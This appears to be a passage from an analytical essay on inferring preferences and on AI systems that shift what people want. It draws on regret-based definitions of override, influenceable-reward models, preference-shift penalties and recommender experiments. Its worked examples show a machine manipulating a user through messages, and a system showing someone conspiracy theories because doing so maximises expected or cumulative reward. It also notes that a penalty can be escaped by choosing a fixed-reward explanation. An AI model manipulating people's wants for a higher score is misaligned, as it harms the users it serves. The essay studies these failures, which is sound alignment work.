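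Crawford and Polisson (2013), in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, proved that a finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases fits one model if and only if it fits the other. The idea is easiest to see with a memory of one day. Let u(x_t, x_{t−1}) be the utility of today's coffee after yesterday's, and let β be the discount factor for one day. Now define

v(x_t, x_{t+1}) = β · u(x_{t+1}, x_t).

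This moves the utility that depends on both Monday's and Tuesday's coffee from Tuesday to Monday. The total over all days stays the same, except at the ends of the record, where the proof can use the same unobserved purchases for both models. If Nora buys more coffee on Tuesday after having some on Monday, perhaps Monday's cup gave her a craving, or perhaps she enjoyed Monday's cup more because she was looking forward to Tuesday's.

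Both models assume that she knows all future prices and plans her purchases in advance, so a surprise might distinguish them. If the price of coffee unexpectedly doubled on Tuesday morning, a craving from Monday would still affect what she bought, but Monday's pleasure in looking forward to coffee would already be over. Crawford and Polisson list other ways to break the equivalence, such as making stronger assumptions about the shape of the utility functions, or knowing that the record includes the beginning or end of the consumer's life. One can also model a habit as a stock that builds up over the whole past.

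Auer (2026), in *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?*, shows how an observer who ignores habits can mistake their effects for a change in taste. In one example, a person eats 2 units of sugar in the first period and 3 in the second, and the price is 1 in both. A tax of 0.3 in the first period lowers the amounts to 1.8 and 2.9. The second amount falls even though the tax has ended, because eating less sugar in the first period weakens the desire for it in the second. Someone who assumed that each period's choice was independent of the other would have to attribute this fall to a weaker taste for sugar, but the person's utility function is the same throughout.

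Auer also works out when a model with habits can fail to explain purchases. The model attaches values to attributes of products, such as sugar and fibre, and lets some attributes be habit-forming. Suppose a household buys three cereals in the same period. The first has a unit of sugar and costs 2, the second has a unit of fibre and costs 3, and the third has a unit of each. If only sugar and fibre matter, the third cereal must cost 5. If it costs 6, no values for the two attributes explain the purchases. Allowing for habits does not help, because any effect of today's sugar on tomorrow's desire is worth the same in both cereals that contain it. Letting tastes change between periods does not help either, because the condition applies to each period separately. This restriction on prices comes from the assumption that the observer has listed every attribute that matters.

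If the prices pass this test, a second test checks whether the household's purchases, in the order it made them, fit a single utility function over present and past attributes. Auer applied both tests to the cereal purchases of 2,282 American households, using 23 attributes and treating sugar and sodium as habit-forming. The price test caused most of the failures, although small price adjustments would usually have removed them. Among households that passed it, allowing for habits brought the purchases closer to consistency. Stockpiling can produce similar patterns, and purchases alone may not distinguish it from habit. Even for a household that passes both tests, the data generally give only a range for how much of sugar's value is today's enjoyment and how much is its effect on tomorrow's desire.

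## When an AI system causes the change in behaviour

An AI system that serves Nora can also change what she does through what it recommends or tells her. Its designers then have to decide whether it changed her wants, changed how she pursues them, or only helped her satisfy wants she already had. If the system uses this judgement to choose its actions, it may score best by changing her in ways that are easy to count as successes.

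### Three explanations of one intervention

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a simple case in an appendix to the 2018 paper. At the start, an AI system either leaves a person alone or picks a new reward and makes the person behave exactly as someone pursuing that reward would. It might do this through manipulative propaganda, drugs or coercive brain surgery. They include the intervention in the state, just as the date is included in the extended theorem.

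Suppose a kitchen machine serves Nora for 100 mornings. If the machine leaves her alone, she makes the drink she likes best, which is worth 0.5 to her each time. The machine can instead begin by sending manipulative messages that make her obsessed with a blue cup. She still makes the same drinks, but she first fetches the cup from another room, which lowers each morning's value by 0.002 under her original reward.

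Her behaviour after the messages has two possible planners. A *rational* planner always does what is best for the reward. A *forced* planner is rational if the machine leaves her alone, but after the messages it outputs the blue-cup routine whatever the reward is. There are also two possible rewards. The *original* reward depends only on her drinks and the time she wastes. The *twisted* reward is the same if the machine leaves her alone, but after the messages it gives 1 for every morning with the blue cup and nothing for anything else. Three combinations fit:

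- *Rational planner, twisted reward.* The messages changed what Nora wants, and she now pursues it rationally.
- *Forced planner, twisted reward.* The messages took away her control, but by coincidence they make her do exactly what she now wants.
- *Forced planner, original reward.* Nora wants what she always wanted, and the messages have overridden it.

The rational planner with the original reward does not fit, because it predicts that she would ignore the blue cup.

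### Defining an override by regret

Only one of these explanations describes Nora as overridden. To make that idea precise, Armstrong and Mindermann start from a compatible planner and reward. An AI system's action overrides the reward if it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour has high regret. They measure the regret of an action a against the best action b that the system could have taken:

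Reg(a, R) = max_b V_R(b) − V_R(a).

Here V_R(b) is what the person's behaviour earns under the reward R after the system takes action b. For Nora's 100 mornings, the values are as follows:

| | Value if the machine leaves her alone | Value after the messages | Regret of leaving her alone | Regret of the messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 50 | 49.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Twisted reward | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

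Under the twisted reward, the messages cause no regret, and a machine that leaves Nora alone counts as overriding her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their definition has no natural default. Even a system that fails to make a person perfectly rational counts as overriding them.

An informal version of the argument, *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values*, instead compares the person's behaviour with the best they could have done after the same action by the system. By this measure, leaving a rational Nora alone has no regret under either reward. Whether the system should intervene still depends on the reward. In the essay's example, an AI system can secretly inject someone with heroin, who then seeks more heroin instead of enjoying a feast. If the injection changes what they want, the heroin is worth 1 and the feast would have been worth ½, so the system should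 inject them. If they still want only what people would endorse as genuine enjoyment, the heroin is worth 0 and the system should not inject them. One could even say that people wanted opioids all along, and that their wants are overridden whenever nobody injects them.

The regret definition can also miss an override. The messages have left Nora obsessed with a cup, but measured by her original reward she loses only 0.2 out of 50, which is not high regret. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

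The essay also suggests testing whether the person's behaviour after the intervention still depends on the reward. An incompetent person would act differently if they wanted something else, but an overridden person would not. The forced planner fails this test and the rational planner passes it. Both planners fit Nora's behaviour, so the test can't show which one she has. The essay therefore presents its model as a way to describe an override, not to detect one.

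### Why a small probability is enough

The machine does not have to believe that the messages would change what Nora wants. Suppose it gives the twisted reward a probability of 0.01 and the original reward a probability of 0.99. If it leaves her alone, it expects a score of 50, because the two rewards agree in that case. If it sends the messages, it expects

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.8 = 50.3.

A machine that maximises expected reward therefore sends them. With the numbers used here, any probability above about 0.4 per cent is enough. Armstrong and Mindermann give the argument in symbols, and these numbers only illustrate it.

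The argument works easily because the system chooses the new reward and can look for one that is very easy to satisfy and whose pursuit hardly interferes with the original. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough prize outweighs a small probability.

Sending the messages still scores higher than leaving Nora alone if we prevent a reward from counting for more just because it is easy to satisfy. We can do this by dividing each reward's values by the highest value the machine can achieve under it, so that the best outcome is always 1. The messages then score 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.996 = 0.9960, and leaving Nora alone scores 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.9950. However, the probability of the reward that favours the messages must now be above about 0.8 per cent, roughly double the previous threshold.

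The designers could also give the twisted reward a probability of zero, which would stop the messages. But a general rule that nothing the machine does can change what Nora wants would be wrong if the machine introduced her to a drink she came to love. Any narrower rule is a normative assumption about which influences produce real wants. The machine can't learn such a rule by watching her, because all three explanations predict the same behaviour, so the probability of 0.01 never changes.

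If Nora is not fully rational, the machine can gain by taking over her behaviour even without the twisted reward. Suppose she is forgetful and earns only 45 of the possible 50. Making her pursue her original reward perfectly would gain 5. A gentle reminder and brain surgery score the same if they lead to the same drinks. Other researchers had argued that a robot should not blindly obey an irrational person, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the darker side of that argument.

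### A model of rewards that an AI system can influence

In the model that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2024, the AI system can influence a person at every step. The person has a cognitive state θ_t, which determines their current reward function, and the system's action a_t affects both the outside world and this cognitive state:

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

This is the probability that the world moves to state s_{t+1} and the person to cognitive state θ_{t+1}. Each reward function can evaluate any step, including steps where the person was in a different cognitive state.

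In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially assigns a reward of 10 to each step without them and −100 to each step with them. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist who assigns 100 to each step with them and −100 to each step without. If we judge each step by the reward Bob assigns at that step, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone scores 30. Over two steps, leaving him alone is better, by 20 to 0. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the system can irreversibly switch a person from one reward to another. If the new reward gives a higher long-run average than any possible under the old one, changing the person becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

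The numbers in Bob's example also fit the case of Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, though she would be glad of the nudges once she felt energetic. Many people would go by Bob's original reward and want the system to leave him alone, but they might approve of nudging Diana. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not determine the right action.

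Carroll and colleagues assume that we know the reward function for each cognitive state and how the AI system's actions change those states. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the problem of whose reward should count remains even with full knowledge. They are right, but their definition of influence also relies on this knowledge. Under this definition, a system influences a person's reward if the probabilities of the possible sequences of cognitive states differ from what they would be if the system did nothing. Nobody observes these sequences, and the paper cites the 2018 theorem as one reason to doubt that a learning method could separate wants from biases.

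### What a penalty on changed preferences measures

A natural safeguard is to penalise an AI system for changing what people want. Suppose the kitchen machine loses λ points for each day Nora's reward differs from what it would have been without the machine. Suppose also that we know exactly how she would behave in both cases. She would drink tea on all of the next 100 days without the machine, but coffee on 60 of them with its recommendations.

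| Explanation | Days on which her reward shifts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed reward and a drifting planner | 0 | 0 |
| Copied rewards and the greedy planner | 60 | 60λ |

No published paper seems to state this consequence, but it follows directly from the extended theorem. If the planner can change, every sequence of rewards fits, so the number of shifts can be anything from 0 to 100. Increasing λ does not help, because the penalty under the fixed reward is always zero. A machine that used the fixed reward to explain Nora's behaviour could therefore manipulate her without penalty. If it used the copied rewards instead, it would incur the same penalty for manipulating her into drinking coffee as for telling her, truthfully, that coffee would not harm her heart.

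Designers must assume something about the planner to get a usable penalty. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) assumed that they knew how users choose content given their preferences. They trained a neural network on past choices to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then trained recommenders to provide content that users would value according to their current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed from random recommendations.

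The table shows the results for simulated users when the recommenders could train on the users' true preference dynamics:

| Value of the content, judged by | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalised recommender scored about 30 per cent lower than the unpenalised one by users' current preferences but far higher by the other two standards. It still did better when both trained only on the learned model of users. However, the simulation leaves out the problem of the unknown planner. How consistently users chose depended on their preferences, with β as high as 4 in one region and about 1 in another, but the method received these values, so it could not mistake a change in consistency for a change in taste.

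Carroll and colleagues also tested the 2022 method with a wrong model of how users choose. The estimated preferences remained fairly accurate, and errors in predicting choices were a good indicator of how wrong the model was. Those errors help compare models that predict different choices, but they can't distinguish a drifting planner from the true explanation, because both predict the same choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the true preferences of real users aren't available for comparison. They mention that penalising changes in behaviour instead would avoid the need for a choice model. That would have the same effect as penalising changes in the copied reward.

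In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose another safeguard, which does not measure shifts. A system should act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. They concede that this may often rule out everything except inaction, and Kanwal and Tran (2026) make the same criticism in *Constructive Alignment*. The extended theorem makes this problem worse if designers do not know the person's possible rewards and include every reward that fits. For each reward R, the set then contains −R as well. A policy that beats inaction by 3 points under R loses to it by 3 under −R, so the safeguard allows only policies that score the same as inaction under every reward.

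Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems inevitably influence people's preferences, and propose limits on how they do so. For example, a system would have to avoid creating too much conflict between a person's short-term wants and longer-term values, and the person would have to endorse the result according to the preferences they end up with. Their model separates preferences from beliefs, but the system has to infer both. After the messages, Nora endorses the result if she now wants the blue cup, and slightly regrets it if she does not. So no one can use an endorsement rule to tell whether the machine manipulated her without first determining what she wants.

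### What experiments on AI systems can show

Randomised experiments let us compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which we can't do by observing one person's life. If a thousand people receive a machine's recommendations and a thousand similar people do not, the difference in their average behaviour shows what the recommendations caused. But the machine's presence can be part of the state, like the places where Nora stays, so Theorem 1 still allows any reward.

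In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how AI companions affect people over time. They adjusted a language model's internal activations to make it more or less inclined to build a relationship with its user. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults were assigned to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Sadness at the end of conversations grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. These versions also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future.

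Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which psychologists also find in addiction. Measuring both gives an observer more evidence than choices alone, but the observer still has to decide which one is the reward. If the reward is liking, the participants' planners changed, because they came to seek something they enjoyed less. If the reward is wanting, their rewards changed. A companion app that served their liking would offer less of this behaviour over time, and one that served their wanting would offer more.

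Some of the growing sadness may not reflect a change in either. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, which could sadden even people whose wants had not changed. The trial found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health after four weeks. If we assume that people's real wants include their health, this is a reason to doubt that the wanting reflects what they really want.

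A model's assumptions can determine in advance whether a change in behaviour counts as a new taste or a change in the planner. In the experiment for *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), eight groups of about a million Netflix users each saw some categories of films and series more often for five weeks. The paper's model assumes that recommendations change only how noticeable a title is, so any extra viewing counts as a change in what people notice, which is part of the planner. That assumption is plausible over five weeks, but the same viewing figures would also fit a model in which people acquire tastes from what they watch.

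Users' behaviour can change because the recommender has changed, even if they have not. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which engagement was higher after a temporary campaign had ended. Users might have formed a habit, or the recommender might have learned from their responses and chosen better content for them. The evidence favours the second explanation, because the content users saw changed in a structured way across 38 categories, whereas a habit would have repeated their earlier viewing patterns. If so, the users may have had the same wants and planners as before but chosen from a different feed.

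It is also hard to find out how people would have changed without an AI system's influence. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment that gave people recommendations based on the preferences of other, randomly chosen users. This resembles the random recommender that Carroll and colleagues used as their natural baseline in 2022. But the posts these people saw were less popular than those shown to the control group, so random recommendations have an influence of their own.

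Some experiments are designed to change the planner. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to influence the way people express preferences so that their answers better match the model an AI system uses to learn from them. It treats the true reward as fixed, so any change in people's answers counts as a change in how they express it. An observer who assumed a fixed planner would conclude from the same answers that people's preferences had changed.

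A more direct way to apply the essay's idea of testing whether behaviour still depends on the reward would be to offer Nora money to use a white cup after the blue-cup messages. If she switches for a small sum, her behaviour still responds to what she gains, which counts against the forced planner. If no sum is large enough, an override becomes more plausible. This assumes that she values money and that the messages did not change how much. Even then, if she refuses one euro but accepts five, she may want the blue cup a little, or she may have a compulsion that five euros can overcome.
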